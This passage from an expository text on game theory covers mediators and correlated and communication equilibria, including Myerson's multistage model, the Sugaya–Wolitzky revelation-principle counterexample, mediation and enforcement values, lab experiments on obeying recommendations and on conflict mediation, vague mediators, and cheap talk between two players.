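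The choice of definition also changes what a mediator seems able to achieve. *The power of mediators* (Fujii, 2025) studies games, such as volunteers choosing tasks, in which each player's payoff equals what they add to the total and extra helpers add less and less. Suppose the players' types are independent. In the least favourable games, the best strategic-form or agent-normal-form equilibrium reaches only about 63% of the highest possible total. Fujii also found a game in which the best communication equilibrium reaches 80%. The best Bayesian solution always reaches 100%, because a mediator that knows the types can recommend the best assignment and any player who departs from it reduces their own payoff.

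The larger set also includes worse equilibria. Strategic-form, agent-normal-form and communication equilibria always achieve at least half of the highest possible total in a broader class of games, again with independent types. Fujii found a Bayesian solution that achieves only 44%.

### What each kind of mechanism can implement

Milchtaich classifies outcomes by the simplest mechanism that can produce them, where a mechanism is any outside source of messages, such as a mediator. He asks whether a player's message depends on that player's own type, whether it depends on the other players' types, whether it is random, and whether it is independent of the messages to others. For both questions about types, he distinguishes a message that doesn't depend on a type from one that depends on it but reveals nothing about it. In the left-or-right game with four combinations of types, for example,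 the mediator's advice reveals nothing about the other player's type, but the mediator must know that type to choose the advice.

These properties give 27 possible kinds of mechanism, many of which can produce the same outcomes. If players follow the mechanism's suggestions, there are seven classes of outcome. If players must also want to follow them, there are 14 or 15, and if they must want to report honestly as well, there are 15, 16 or 17. The exact numbers are unknown because Milchtaich could not determine whether some of the classes coincide. Without private information there are three classes, which correspond to Nash equilibria without randomizing, Nash equilibria with randomizing, and correlated equilibria.

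The number of classes grows because extra information can give players a reason to disobey. If incentives didn't matter, a mechanism could always send a player the advice for all of their possible types and let them follow the advice for their actual type. In one of Milchtaich's examples, a player told to go left thinks that the other player is type + with probability 0.6, and is willing to obey. If the player also saw that the advice for their other type was "left", that probability would rise to almost 0.7, and one of the player's types would do better to go right when it is above 2/3.

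A mediator may need to randomize to keep players honest, even when the intended outcome involves no randomness. In an example that Milchtaich takes from Dino Gerardi, two players report their types to a mediator, who advises a third. Each of the two is either ordinary or special, and they can't both be special. If both claim to be special, the mediator knows that someone has lied but not who.

Suppose that, with probability q, the mediator then recommends an action that punishes the first reporter, and otherwise recommends one that punishes the second. An ordinary first reporter is equally likely to face an ordinary or a special partner. Falsely claiming to be special gains 2 against an ordinary partner and loses 4q against a special one, so the first reporter will be honest only if q is at least 1/2. By the same calculation, the second reporter will be honest only if q is at most 1/2, so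 q must be exactly 1/2.

### Choosing a definition

Strategic-form correlated equilibrium suits a mediator that receives no reports and can't tailor its messages to a player's type. *Folk Theorems for Social Learning* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2026) uses a version for repeated games to study people who learn from each other's actions. Its mediator sends private, possibly correlated messages but receives no reports, so players' information can reach others only through their actions. Agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium makes sense only if something ensures that each player sees only the advice for their actual type.

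Communication equilibrium is the right concept for a mediator that relies on reports it can't check, such as a transport planner who asks commuters about their schedules. If the planner already has the schedules or can verify them, the Bayesian solution applies, with belief invariance added if the advice must not reveal anything about other commuters. Bayes correlated equilibrium applies when the mediator also knows things that no player does, such as which line is about to close.

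## Mediators in games with several stages

The mediators described so far advise players who each act once. But commuters choose a route every morning, and a firm may deal with the same worker for years. Over several stages, players get new information, partly from what others have done, and a mediator can adapt its advice to events. It can also deter players from disobeying by recommending later actions that hurt those who do, if the other players are willing to take those actions.

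### Myerson's model

Roger Myerson's *Multistage Games with Communication* (1986) divides a game into a fixed number of stages, each with four steps.

1. Each player privately learns something new, which may depend on everything that has happened so far.
2. Each player privately reports to the mediator what they have just learned and what they did in the previous stage.
3. The mediator privately recommends an action to each player for the current stage only.
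4. The players choose their actions.

The mediator remembers every report and recommendation, and its advice can depend on all of them. It has no stake in the outcome and commits to its rule before the game begins. The players know the rule but see only their own messages.

In a game with several stages, a communication equilibrium is a rule for the mediator under which no player gains from any plan of lying, disobeying or both, however many stages the plan covers. Forges showed in 1986 that the revelation principle still holds for Nash equilibrium, because the simulation argument works stage by stage. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) shows how to compute the best such equilibrium efficiently.

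### Why a mediator should reveal little

A player obeys a recommendation if obeying is best on average across all the situations in which they might receive it. A mediator that reveals more splits those situations into groups, and the player must then be willing to obey in every group. A player who would obey in every group would also obey on average, but the reverse is not always true. The mediator therefore loses nothing by keeping past reports, past advice and later plans secret, and it may gain.

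Makris and Renou (2023), in *Information design in multistage games*, give a two-stage example. Row chooses top or bottom, and Column then chooses left or right without seeing Row's choice.

| | Column goes left | Column goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses top** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Row chooses bottom** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Bottom is better for Row whatever Column does, so Column expects bottom and plays right, and each player gets 1. If Column could see Row's choice before moving, Column would play left after top and right after bottom. Row would then choose top, and each player would get 2.

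A mediator that sees Row's choice can raise Row's payoff further by telling Column less. It recommends top or bottom to Row with equal probability, then tells Column to go left if Row obeyed and right if Row didn't. When the advice is top, Row gets 2 by obeying and 1 by disobeying. When the advice is bottom, Row gets 3 by obeying. On hearing "left", Column thinks top and bottom are equally likely and expects 1 from either reply, so Column has no reason to disobey.

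Row's expected payoff is 2.5. No information could raise it further, because Column can always secure 1 by going right. If the mediator also revealed Row's choice, Column would go right whenever Row chose bottom, and the gain would disappear.

This mediator has to see Row's choice directly. If it had to ask, Row would choose bottom and claim to have obeyed, so Column would go right. Row also has to move first. If Column moved first, the table would be the same, but the mediator could no longer make Column's action depend on whether Row obeyed, and each player would get 1.

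### Information that arrives during the game

Makris and Renou use this kind of mediator to extend Bayes correlated equilibrium to several stages. The mediator knows everything that has happened, remembers its own advice and follows a fixed rule. As in one-stage games, it can sustain exactly the outcomes that could arise in Nash equilibrium if players received some extra information, but they may now receive that information as the game goes on.

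An analyst could apply the result to central banks' weekly auctions of short-term loans. The central banks publish the auction format, but outsiders can't tell what each bidder has learned from earlier rounds.

The result also shows that an action can be worth taking for the information it brings. Suppose a person chooses twice among left, centre and right. Left always yields 0. In one state of the world only centre yields 1, in the other only right does, and the two states are equally likely. Guessing between centre and right both times gives an expected total of 1. If the person learns the state only by choosing left first, they can get the same total by choosing left and then the action that yields 1. Earlier work by de Oliveira and Lamba ruled out this pattern of choices because it assumed that what people learn doesn't depend on what they do.

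The theorem applies only when messages do nothing except convey information. If a message also changes what happens later, the players may reach outcomes that even a mediator who sees everything could not produce by giving advice.

### Threats and codominated actions

A mediator can support a Nash equilibrium with threats that nobody would carry out. For example, in the version of Chicken where Row moves first and Column sees the move, the mediator could advise Column to dare whatever Row does.

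Myerson identified the actions that a mediator can never credibly recommend and called them codominated. An action is codominated if no belief compatible with the player's own information could justify it, given that everyone will avoid codominated actions in later stages. In Chicken, one finds them by working backwards:

- **Column has seen Row dare.** Swerving brings 2 and daring 0, so daring is codominated.
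- **Column has seen Row swerve.** Daring brings 7 and swerving 6, so swerving is codominated.
- **Row moves.** Given those replies, daring brings 7 and swerving 2, so swerving is codominated. It would have been the better choice against a Column who always dared.

The only remaining outcome is that Row dares and Column swerves. When several players act in the same stage, the test applies to them jointly. An action can fail the test because justifying it would require giving another player advice they would refuse.

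Myerson's solution concept, sequential communication equilibrium, has three parts: the mediator's rule, a list of every recommendation it may make, and the players' beliefs in every situation, including those that should never arise. In all these situations, players who have never lied to the mediator must want to stay honest and obey, even if they have disobeyed before.

He proved that an outcome satisfies this definition exactly when it arises in a Nash equilibrium where the players are honest and obedient and the mediator never recommends a codominated action, even after someone deviates. An analyst can therefore delete the codominated actions and solve the linear inequalities for a communication equilibrium of the remaining game.

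Empty threats can matter even in a single stage if some combinations of types are impossible. A mediator that hears an impossible combination knows that someone has lied. In an example from *Sequential Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Communication* (Gerardi and Myerson, 2005), the mediator keeps one player honest by threatening to answer such reports with advice that would hurt both players. The other player, who is the only one to act, would ignore this advice, knowing that a different action was better. Without the threat, communication achieves nothing in that game. If every combination of types is possible, honest players never hear advice they should not have expected, and sequential rationality rules nothing out.

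### Where the revelation principle fails

Economists often use a stricter concept, the sequential equilibrium of David Kreps and Robert Wilson, which restricts what players may believe after a surprise. Players' beliefs must be the limit of what they would infer if everyone made every possible mistake with some small probability, independently of the others, as those probabilities shrink to zero. *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) applies this concept to Myerson's model and lets the mediator make mistakes too. It shows that canonical mediators can then no longer achieve every outcome that other mediators can.

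Their counterexample has two players and three periods.

1. Player 1 chooses A, B or C.
2. Player 1 privately sees the result of a fair coin toss, n or p. The mediator, which also acts in this game, then chooses A or B.
3. Player 2 and the mediator learn whether the mediator's choice matched player 1's. Player 2 then decides whether to punish player 1.

Player 1 gains 1 from a mismatch, loses 1 if player 2 punishes, and loses 3 by choosing C, so choosing C is never worthwhile. Player 2 loses 1 by punishing, or nothing if player 1 chose C and the coin showed p.

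The mediator wants player 1 to choose A or B with equal probability, match the mediator's own choice and avoid punishment. It can toss a coin to pick a letter, recommend that letter to player 1, choose the same letter itself, and tell player 2 to punish any mismatch. Player 1 gets 0 by obeying. If player 1 switches letters, it gains 1 and then loses 1 from the punishment, so it has no reason to disobey.

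This is a Nash equilibrium, and punishing is not codominated, because it costs nothing if player 1 chose C and saw p. But player 2 must be certain of exactly that when the mediator recommends punishment. A canonical mediator can't create such certainty:

- It can never recommend C, even by mistake, because player 1 would not obey. Player 1 can therefore reach C only by mistake, after hearing "A" or "B".
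- It can't spare everyone who reports C. A player who had switched from A to B would then report C as well and escape punishment.
- It must be equally likely to recommend punishment after "C and n" and after "C and p". Otherwise a player who had chosen C would report whichever coin result was safer.
- Player 2, when told to punish, therefore thinks the chance of "C and p" is at most one half. Punishing costs at least 0.5 on average, so player 2 refuses.

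Once player 2 won't punish, player 1 can secure an expected payoff of 0.5 by ignoring the advice and choosing A or B at random, so the intended outcome no longer holds.

### How the mediator's mistakes repair the result

The remedy is to add one more message, which Sugaya and Wolitzky call a "free pass". With it, the mediator promises not to recommend punishment, whatever player 1 does or reports, unless the mediator makes another mistake. The mediator never sends this message on purpose but might send it by accident. If player 1 receives it, they no longer have a reason to fear being honest and will admit to having chosen C.

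Player 2 now has two ways to explain a mismatch followed by advice to punish. Player 1 may have disobeyed, or the mediator may have sent a free pass by mistake, after which player 1 chose C by mistake and honestly reported "C and p", and the mediator then recommended punishment by mistake.

The free-pass story needs three mistakes, but each of them can be more likely than simple disobedience. Suppose each has probability 1/k, while a player who hears "A" or "B" makes each of the two wrong choices with probability only 1/k⁴. The free-pass story then has a probability of about 1/(2k³), including the coin toss, and simple disobedience has a probability of about 2/k⁴. Player 2's doubt that player 1 chose C and saw p is about 3% if k is 100 and about 0.3% if k is 1,000. In the limit, as k grows, player 2 is certain that player 1 chose C and saw p, and is willing to punish.

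In this game, the mediator could use the message "C" as the free pass, since it has no other use. Sugaya and Wolitzky extend the example so that the mediator also needs "C" as a genuine recommendation, and the free pass then requires an additional message. They prove that one additional message to each player in each period is enough in every game of this kind. With it, sequential equilibrium allows exactly the outcomes that Myerson described. An analyst can therefore still find the achievable outcomes by deleting codominated actions and considering honest, obedient players, even though the mediator may need additional messages to achieve them.

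Canonical mediators remain sufficient in several important classes of games:

- games with only one player besides the mediator
- games in which no player can ever be sure that another has deviated
- social-learning games, in which each player acts once and cares only about their own action and the state of the world
- games in which the players only report and the mediator makes all the decisions
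- games in which payoffs add up across periods and private information doesn't affect them, such as a finitely repeated game with known payoffs

Sequential rationality still rules out some Nash outcomes in repeated games, but none in the other classes. The counterexample requires an action that is credible after some histories but not others, so that the mediator depends on honest reports from players who have deviated. Most of these games have no such action.

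Small changes can take a game out of these classes. An earlier version of *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2019) mentions a model in which a planner persuades commuters to try unfamiliar routes. The revelation principle holds there because commuters don't affect each other's journeys. If they chose routes repeatedly and caused congestion, the principle might fail.

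### A mediator that never makes mistakes

The repair depends on players thinking the mediator might have erred. If they are sure it follows its rule perfectly, they must blame any unexpected advice on another player. Gerardi and Myerson study this case in single-stage games. With three or more players, the mediator can still achieve every sequential communication equilibrium, because the players' own mistakes can take the place of the mediator's. With two players, a perfectly reliable mediator may be unable to achieve some of these equilibria.

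### How the best advice changes over time

These theorems describe which outcomes are possible, but not how a mediator should behave over a long relationship. *Dynamic mediation and moral hazard* (Vong, 2025) works this out for a firm that mediates between one long-term worker and a series of clients who each appear once. Each client accepts or rejects the worker, who, if accepted, privately exerts effort or shirks. Effort makes a good result more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The worker prefers shirking, and clients want to accept only if effort is likely enough. The firm can't use pay as an incentive.

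Without mediation, the best equilibria combine rewards and punishments. Clients accept and the worker exerts effort, but bad results can trigger temporary or even permanent rejection. Some of these punishments fall on a worker who exerted effort but was unlucky.

The firm can do better with private messages. It commits in advance to a rule that can depend on all past messages and results, which the firm observes directly. The rule tracks the average payoff the worker can expect from then on.

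- **When this promised payoff is high**, the firm holds a secret lottery. It always tells the client to accept. It sometimes tells the worker to shirk, and then ignores the result. Otherwise it asks for effort, and raises the promised payoff to its maximum after a good result or lowers it after a bad one.
- **When the promised payoff is in the middle**, the firm always asks for effort, and again rewards good results and penalizes bad ones.
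- **When the promised payoff is low**, the firm may tell clients to reject the worker, and does so more often the lower it is.

In practice, the firm might tell the worker that nobody will evaluate today's output, or quietly extend a deadline. Clients accept because they don't know which instruction the worker received, and the worker is still likely enough to make an effort.

Suppose that in each period the worker gets 4 from acceptance with effort, 7 from acceptance while shirking and 0 from rejection. Effort produces a good result 90% of the time and shirking 60% of the time, and clients accept if effort is at least as likely as shirking. By Vong's formulas, a patient worker can average at most 3 without mediation, which is the 4 from effort minus 1 lost to the rejections needed to deter shirking. With mediation the maximum is 5. The firm can let the worker shirk half the time while the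 promised payoff is at its highest, which raises the average before rejections to 5.5 and reduces the loss from rejections to 0.5.

Without a mediator, the worker can't gain in this way. A worker who shirks only some of the time must be indifferent between effort and shirking, and so gets no benefit from the chance to shirk. The mediator removes the need for indifference by treating the same bad result differently depending on the secret instruction. If it treated all bad results alike, the worker would again have to be indifferent and would lose the gain.

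The private phase eventually ends, because even a worker who always follows instructions will at some point have enough bad luck to push the promised payoff so low that the lottery ends for good. From then on the firm could make all its messages public, and only the carrot and stick remain, as without a mediator. The average client also gains from mediation if the worker is patient enough, since the early risk of shirking then matters less and the firm needs fewer rejections. But some rejections are always necessary, so even the best mediator can't achieve full efficiency, however patient the worker is.

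## What a mediator is worth, and whether people obey one

In Chicken, a mediator raises each driver's expected payoff from 14/3 to 21/4. Each would get 6 if someone could order them both to swerve. *On the Value of Correlation* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2008) expresses these two gaps as ratios.

The mediation value is the best total payoff in a correlated equilibrium divided by the best total payoff in a Nash equilibrium. It measures what players gain from a mediator who can only give advice. The enforcement value is the best total payoff of any outcome divided by the best total payoff in a correlated equilibrium. It measures what players would gain if the mediator could also give orders. In Chicken, the best total is 28/3 in a Nash equilibrium, 21/2 in a correlated equilibrium and 12 over all outcomes, so the mediation value is 9/8 and the enforcement value is 8/7.

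The ratios make sense only when no payoff is negative, and they depend on where the payoff scale puts zero. Adding 10 to every payoff in Chicken changes nobody's incentives but lowers the mediation value from 1.125 to about 1.04. The mediation value also uses the best Nash equilibrium as its baseline, so players who would otherwise be stuck in a worse one have more to gain from a mediator.

### How large the ratios can be

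When two players have two actions each, the mediation value is at most 4/3. Chicken helps to explain why. Its best lottery is the mixed Nash equilibrium with the crash, which has probability 1/9, removed. Dividing the other three probabilities by 8/9 gives the mediator's probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Because the payoff from a crash is zero, this raises the total payoff by a factor of 9/8.

Removing a crash that has probability 1/4 in the mixed equilibrium multiplies the total by at most 4/3. A likelier crash doesn't let a mediator add more, because one of the unequal equilibria then has a higher total than the mixed one and becomes the benchmark. Ashlagi and colleagues prove that a mediator can't improve on the best equilibrium by more than a factor of 4/3 in any game of this size, and they construct games that come arbitrarily close to that bound.

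The limit disappears if one player has a third action or a third player joins. In one of their examples, player 1 chooses top or bottom, player 2 chooses left or right, and player 3 chooses near or far. The table lists the payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

| Players 2 and 3 choose | Player 1 chooses top | Player 1 chooses bottom |
|---|---|---|
| **Left and near** | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
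| **Right and near** | 2, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| **Left and far** | 4, 4, 0 | 5, 0, 0 |
| **Right and far** | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 3, 0 |

In every Nash equilibrium, player 2 chooses left, player 3 chooses near, and everyone gets nothing. Randomizing separately doesn't give the players a better equilibrium, because player 2 would randomize only if player 1 chose top with probability 3/7, and player 3 only if that probability were 1/2.

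A mediator can toss one coin to choose between top and bottom, and another to choose between "right and near" and "left and far". When player 2 hears "left", player 3 must have heard "far", so player 2 expects 2 from obeying and 1.5 from disobeying. When player 2 hears "right", player 2 gets the same payoff either way. The other two players also have no reason to disobey, and the three payoffs total 4.25 on average. The mediation value is therefore infinite, because every Nash equilibrium of this game is worth zero. In a two-player game, that can happen only if every payoff is zero.

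### Crowded roads

Congestion games are a more practical test of a mediator's value. Each player picks a facility, such as a road, and gets a payoff that depends on how many players pick it. If there are two players and crowding never helps, a mediator can't raise the highest total payoff the players can reach in equilibrium. Either both players prefer the best road even when they share it, or taking the two best roads separately gives the highest total and is an equilibrium without a mediator.

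Adding a third player changes this. Suppose a player alone on road A gets 10,000, while two players there get 4 each and three get 3.99 each. A player alone on road B gets 4.01, but players who share it get nothing. The total payoff in the best Nash equilibrium is just over 12.

A mediator can send one randomly chosen player to road B most of the time, but about one time in 400 send two there and leave the third alone on road A. A player sent to road B can't tell whether another player was sent there too. Obeying gains the player 0.02 if no one else was sent and loses 4 if someone was, and at these odds the expected gain just covers the expected loss. The players' total payoff now averages about 37. Ashlagi and colleagues use payoffs of this form to show that the mediation value can be arbitrarily large.

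The example depends on one enormous prize. If payoffs fall linearly as users are added, the mediation value with two roads is at most about 1.618 for any number of players, and the largest value in the examples given is only 9/8. *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game* (2013) studies people who choose between going out and staying at home, and finds conditions under which the best correlated equilibrium is no better than the best Nash equilibrium.

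The enforcement value has no upper limit, even in the smallest games. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player gets 100 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 101 and the other player gets 0. A mediator who only gives advice can't stop either player from defecting, so the players' total payoff is 2 in the only correlated equilibrium, compared with 200 if both cooperate.

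### Do people follow recommendations?

These ratios assume that players obey whenever obeying is an equilibrium. Cason and Sharma tested this in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, using a version of Chicken. Each player got 3 if they crashed and 39 if both swerved. If only one swerved, that player got 9 and the other got 48. The mediator recommended each of the two unequal outcomes with probability 0.375 and both swerving with probability 0.25. If both players obeyed, they would average 31.1 each, compared with 20.4 in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

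In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010), subjects followed the advice roughly 80% of the time and earned well above the mixed equilibrium payoff. However, under the experiment's lottery, a player told to swerve expected 21 from either swerving or daring if the other player was certain to obey, so even slight doubt about the other player could make daring the better choice.

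Cason and Sharma then had subjects play against robots that always followed recommendations. The subjects followed them too, even when another person received the robot's earnings. Subjects who faced humans had therefore disobeyed because they were unsure what the other player would do, rather than because they cared about the other player's earnings.

When a lottery raises everyone's payoff, it is unclear whether people obey because obeying is an equilibrium or because they like the outcome. To separate these motives, Duffy and Feltovich announced four lotteries in a game of Chicken. Each player got 7 if both swerved and nothing if neither did. If only one swerved, that player got 3 and the other got 9. The game's mixed Nash equilibrium pays each player 5.4.

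| Lottery | Both swerve | Each unequal outcome | Crash | Payoff to each if both obey | Correlated equilibrium? | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 6.33 | Yes | Higher |
| Nash | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 6 | Yes | Higher |
| Bad | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | Yes | Lower |
| Very good | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 6.8 | No | Lower |

Subjects typically followed the advice only if it came from a correlated equilibrium that improved on the Nash equilibria. Under the very good lottery, a player told to swerve expects about 6.6 from obeying and 8 from daring, which gives them a reason to disobey. Their disobedience suggests that subjects weren't following advice just to please the experimenters.

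The bad lottery is more revealing, because subjects often disobeyed the mediator even though each should obey if the other does. A player told to dare expects 6 from obeying and 5.67 from swerving, and a player told to swerve knows that the other was told to dare. The subjects' disobedience doesn't contradict the theory, because ignoring the mediator is also an equilibrium and can give higher payoffs. *Coordination via correlation* points out that a device that adds equilibria can improve payoffs but also makes it harder for players to settle on one. People in these experiments seem to have judged whether the mediator was worth listening to.

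### Mediating a conflict

A mediator that collects private information also needs honest reports. Johannes Hörner, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani published a model of this problem in 2015, building on an idea of Myerson's. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested the model.

Two players dispute a resource worth 100, and each privately knows whether they are strong or weak. If they fight, only 70 is left. A strong player facing a weak one takes all of it, and two players of the same strength get 35 each. The mediator hears a private report from each player and can recommend an equal split, recommend 70 for one player and 30 for the other, or refuse to mediate. If the mediator refuses or either player rejects the recommendation, the players fight. The mediator wants peace but has no information, money or power of its own.

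When each player is strong with probability 1/2, the optimal programme works as follows:

- **Both report weakness:** recommend an equal split.
- **One reports strength:** recommend 70 for that player with probability 5/8, and otherwise an equal split.
- **Both report strength:** recommend an equal split half the time, and otherwise refuse.

The threat of refusal deters weak players from claiming to be strong. Lying brings better offers but risks a war in which they get nothing, so their expected payoff is 43.75 whether they lie or tell the truth.

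The equal split hides the other player's report. A strong player who knew that the opponent was weak would fight for 70. But an honest strong player who hears "50 each" thinks the opponent is strong with probability 4/7. Fighting then has an expected payoff of 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50, which is no better than accepting. If everyone is honest and accepts, there is peace 87.5% of the time. A mediator whose advice revealed the other player's report could achieve peace at most 80% of the time.

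Hiding reports helps only in some conflicts. When each player is strong with probability 1/3, the optimal mediator reveals the reports and must refuse more often, and the chance of peace falls to 78%. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay found in a similar model that a mediator can't improve on direct talk if players instead have private information about their own costs of fighting.

### More honesty but no more peace

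Casella and colleagues ran 12 sessions with 12 subjects each, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. Subjects played 20 rounds with direct talk, 20 with a computer mediator and 20 with another subject as mediator, and changed partners every round. In direct talk they exchanged messages and then made demands. The computer ran the optimal programme, which stayed on screen for everyone to see.

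| | Weak players honest, strength probability 1/2 | Peace, strength probability 1/2 | Weak players honest, strength probability 1/3 | Peace, strength probability 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct talk | 31% | 57% | 30% | 49% |
| Human mediator | 38% | 50% | 49% | 40% |
| Computer mediator | 57% | 55% | 64% | 46% |
| Best equilibrium with a mediator | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 78% |

Weak players were honest about twice as often with the computer mediator as in direct talk, but peace was no more frequent. Human mediators did worst. They earned 60 if their recommendation was accepted, 20 if it was rejected and 40 if they declined to make one, and they couldn't commit to a rule in advance. Their recommendations were broadly similar to the computer's, but they were too reluctant to decline when both players claimed to be strong.

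When the probability of being strong was 1/2, the computer brought less peace than predicted, mainly because weak players who claimed to be strong triggered more refusals and honest strong players rejected more than a third of the equal splits.

### How small lies undo the best equilibrium

Suppose one weak player in ten claims to be strong, and everyone else is honest. A strong player offered an equal split then sees about a 56% chance that the opponent is strong, down from 57%. Fighting has an expected payoff of 50.3, so the player should reject the offer.

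Other strong players reason the same way. If strong opponents will reject the equal split anyway, accepting it matters only against weak ones, and fighting those yields 70. So all strong players should reject the split, and the frequency of peace falls from 87.5% to about 53%, even though nine in ten weak players are still honest. Casella and colleagues prove that whenever the optimal programme relies on hiding reports, any lying, however rare, has this effect. Even when everyone is honest, there is a second equilibrium in which strong players reject every equal split.

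The subjects lied far more than this but rejected less often than the theory predicts. Strong players accepted about 60% of equal splits. Through these mistakes, 93% of subjects lost less than 5% of their best possible expected payoff when playing as strong, and 64% did when playing as weak. Individuals therefore had little reason to correct choices that together caused many wars.

Hiding reports can't be the whole explanation, because mediation also failed to bring more peace when the probability of a player being strong was 1/3 and the programme revealed the reports. In that case, many strong players claimed to be weak and then rejected the equal split. They would have earned at least as much by being honest, but the difference was small.

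These results count against using the theoretically best mediator without a safety margin. An optimal programme gives players only just enough incentive to be honest and obey, since any extra incentive could be traded for more of the desired outcome. Under the best lottery for Chicken, a driver told to swerve is likewise indifferent between obeying and driving straight. The uniform lottery lowers each driver's payoff by only 0.25 and makes obedience strictly better. Casella and colleagues suggest changing the programme so that honesty and obedience are strictly better, but they didn't test this. They also describe an experiment by Andreas Blume, Ernest Lai and Wooyoung Lim in which only one side had private information and the mediator was deliberately suboptimal. Mediation in that experiment increased honesty and brought moderate gains.

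### Mediators that keep their lottery vague

So far the players have known the mediator's lottery. In *Coordination Mechanisms with Partially Specified Probabilities*, Giordano (2026) studies a mediator who discloses only some facts about it. The players adopt as their belief one of the lotteries that fit those facts. In the leading case, they choose the one with maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the facts allow. The players then do what is best under that belief, while the real lottery determines what happens.

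In Chicken, the mediator could disclose only that it never tells both drivers to dare. Drivers who assume the other three outcomes are equally likely will obey. The mediator can then tell both to swerve every time, so each gets 6. No correlated equilibrium gives both drivers 6, because a driver who knew the other would always swerve would dare.

The same method can hurt the drivers. Suppose the mediator sends each driver one of three messages without disclosing how likely each message is. The plan is to swerve on the first two and dare on the third, and each driver expects the other to follow it. Each then thinks the other will swerve with probability 2/3, which makes swerving and daring equally good, so following the plan is a best reply. If the mediator always sends both drivers the third message, they crash every time.

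Giordano proves that, when payoffs are rational numbers, a vague mediator can produce any mixture of the action combinations that occur in some correlated equilibrium, though it may need many more messages than there are actions. In Chicken, these combinations include every possible outcome. Even a vague mediator cannot produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because cooperation never occurs in a correlated equilibrium of that game.

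Vagueness can also mislead a single decision maker. In one of Giordano's examples, a third of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who discloses how the evidence is produced can secure convictions in at most two thirds of cases. Suppose the prosecutor instead always sends the less favourable of two possible reports, and discloses only that a guilty defendant would never receive the other. A judge who assumes that innocent defendants receive each report half the time will then think guilt and innocence equally likely, and will convict everyone.

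None of these mediators makes a false statement, so a rule against lying would not stop them. To protect players, a mediator would have to disclose the whole lottery and let them check that it uses the lottery it disclosed. Full disclosure limits the mediator to correlated equilibria, which in Chicken lowers each driver's payoff by 0.75 compared with the benevolent deception. But drivers who can't see the lottery can't tell that deception from the one that makes them crash.

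The theory also assumes that players don't learn from experience. Drivers who met repeatedly would soon notice that nobody dared. Giordano leaves learning, and the effect of vague disclosure on welfare, for later work. An experiment could start with the very good lottery, which subjects often disobeyed when they knew its probabilities. The theory predicts that subjects would obey if they knew only that it never recommended a crash.

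## Two players who can only talk

Players who don't trust a mediator might try to coordinate just by talking to each other. Two people can toss a fair coin by talking, even if neither trusts the other. When both know all the payoffs, talking can do little more than that. When one has private information, a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, though often less than a mediator.

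### Tossing a coin by conversation

Suppose Row and Column want to decide at random who dares in Chicken, but have no coin that both can see. Each privately picks 0 or 1, and they announce their picks simultaneously. If the picks match, Row dares and Column swerves. Otherwise, Column dares and Row swerves. Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns described this procedure, the jointly controlled lottery, in 1968, while working on a Cold War project for the US disarmament agency (Forges 2019, *Games with incomplete information*).

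Neither player can bias the result. Suppose Column picks 0 and 1 with equal probability, and Row picks 0 with probability r. The picks match with probability

r × 1/2 + (1 − r) × 1/2 = 1/2,

whatever r is. The same holds with the roles reversed, so each player has to trust only their own coin. For other odds, both players can pick a number from 1 to n, add the two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by n. As long as one of them picks evenly, every remainder is equally likely.

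The proof fails if one player speaks first. If Column hears Row's pick before answering, Column can always announce the opposite, dare, and earn 7.

### Why talk can't match a mediator in Chicken

When two players talk, both hear everything said. Each may also toss private coins and let the results influence what they say and do. Row's tosses start out independent of Column's, and each message depends only on the speaker's own tosses and on what both players have already heard. Someone who knows the whole conversation therefore learns nothing more about Column's tosses by seeing Row's.

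After any conversation, the players choose their actions independently, and each action must be a best reply to what that player expects of the other, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Vida and Forges point out that talk between two players with no private information can therefore produce only averages of Nash equilibria.

In Chicken, no such average gives both drivers more than 14/3, so they can't reach the mediator's 21/4 each however long they talk. The joint coin toss gives each driver only 4.5, less than the mixed equilibrium does. To exceed the 14/3 limit, they need more than open conversation, such as a third participant or encryption.

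### Talking when one player knows more

Talk can do more when one player, the sender, knows something that the other, the receiver, doesn't. In *Long Cheap Talk*, Aumann and Hart (2003) characterized the payoffs two such players can reach if they may talk for as long as they like. The players' conversations alternate between two kinds of step.

- **Revelation.** The sender says something that changes the receiver's belief about the sender's type. A type that sometimes sends one message and sometimes another must expect the same payoff from both, or it would always send the better one. The belief therefore changes, but the sender's expected payoffs don't.
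- **Compromise.** The players use a jointly controlled lottery to decide how to continue. The lottery is unrelated to the sender's type, so the belief stays the same, but the expected payoffs change with the result.

At each step, the receiver's belief and the payoffs each equal the average of their possible next values. A process with this property is called a martingale. A gambler's wealth in a series of fair bets is an example. A dimartingale is a martingale in which the belief and the sender's payoffs never change in the same step. Players can reach a payoff by talking if some dimartingale starts at that payoff and ends at points where they can stop talking and play an equilibrium, given what the receiver then believes.

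The standard model of a biased expert shows why a lottery between two revelations can help. Only the expert knows the state, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The decision maker wants to choose a number equal to the state, while the expert wants the choice to be higher by a fixed bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen number and their ideal. If the bias is above 1/4, the expert can't convey anything useful in a single message. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2004 that a conversation with a lottery can still convey useful information for biases up to about 0.35.

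Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, describe how these conversations work. For a bias of 0.3, one of them goes roughly as follows:

1. The expert says whether the state is "middling", meaning between 0.05 and 0.96. If it is, the talk ends and the decision maker chooses 0.50.
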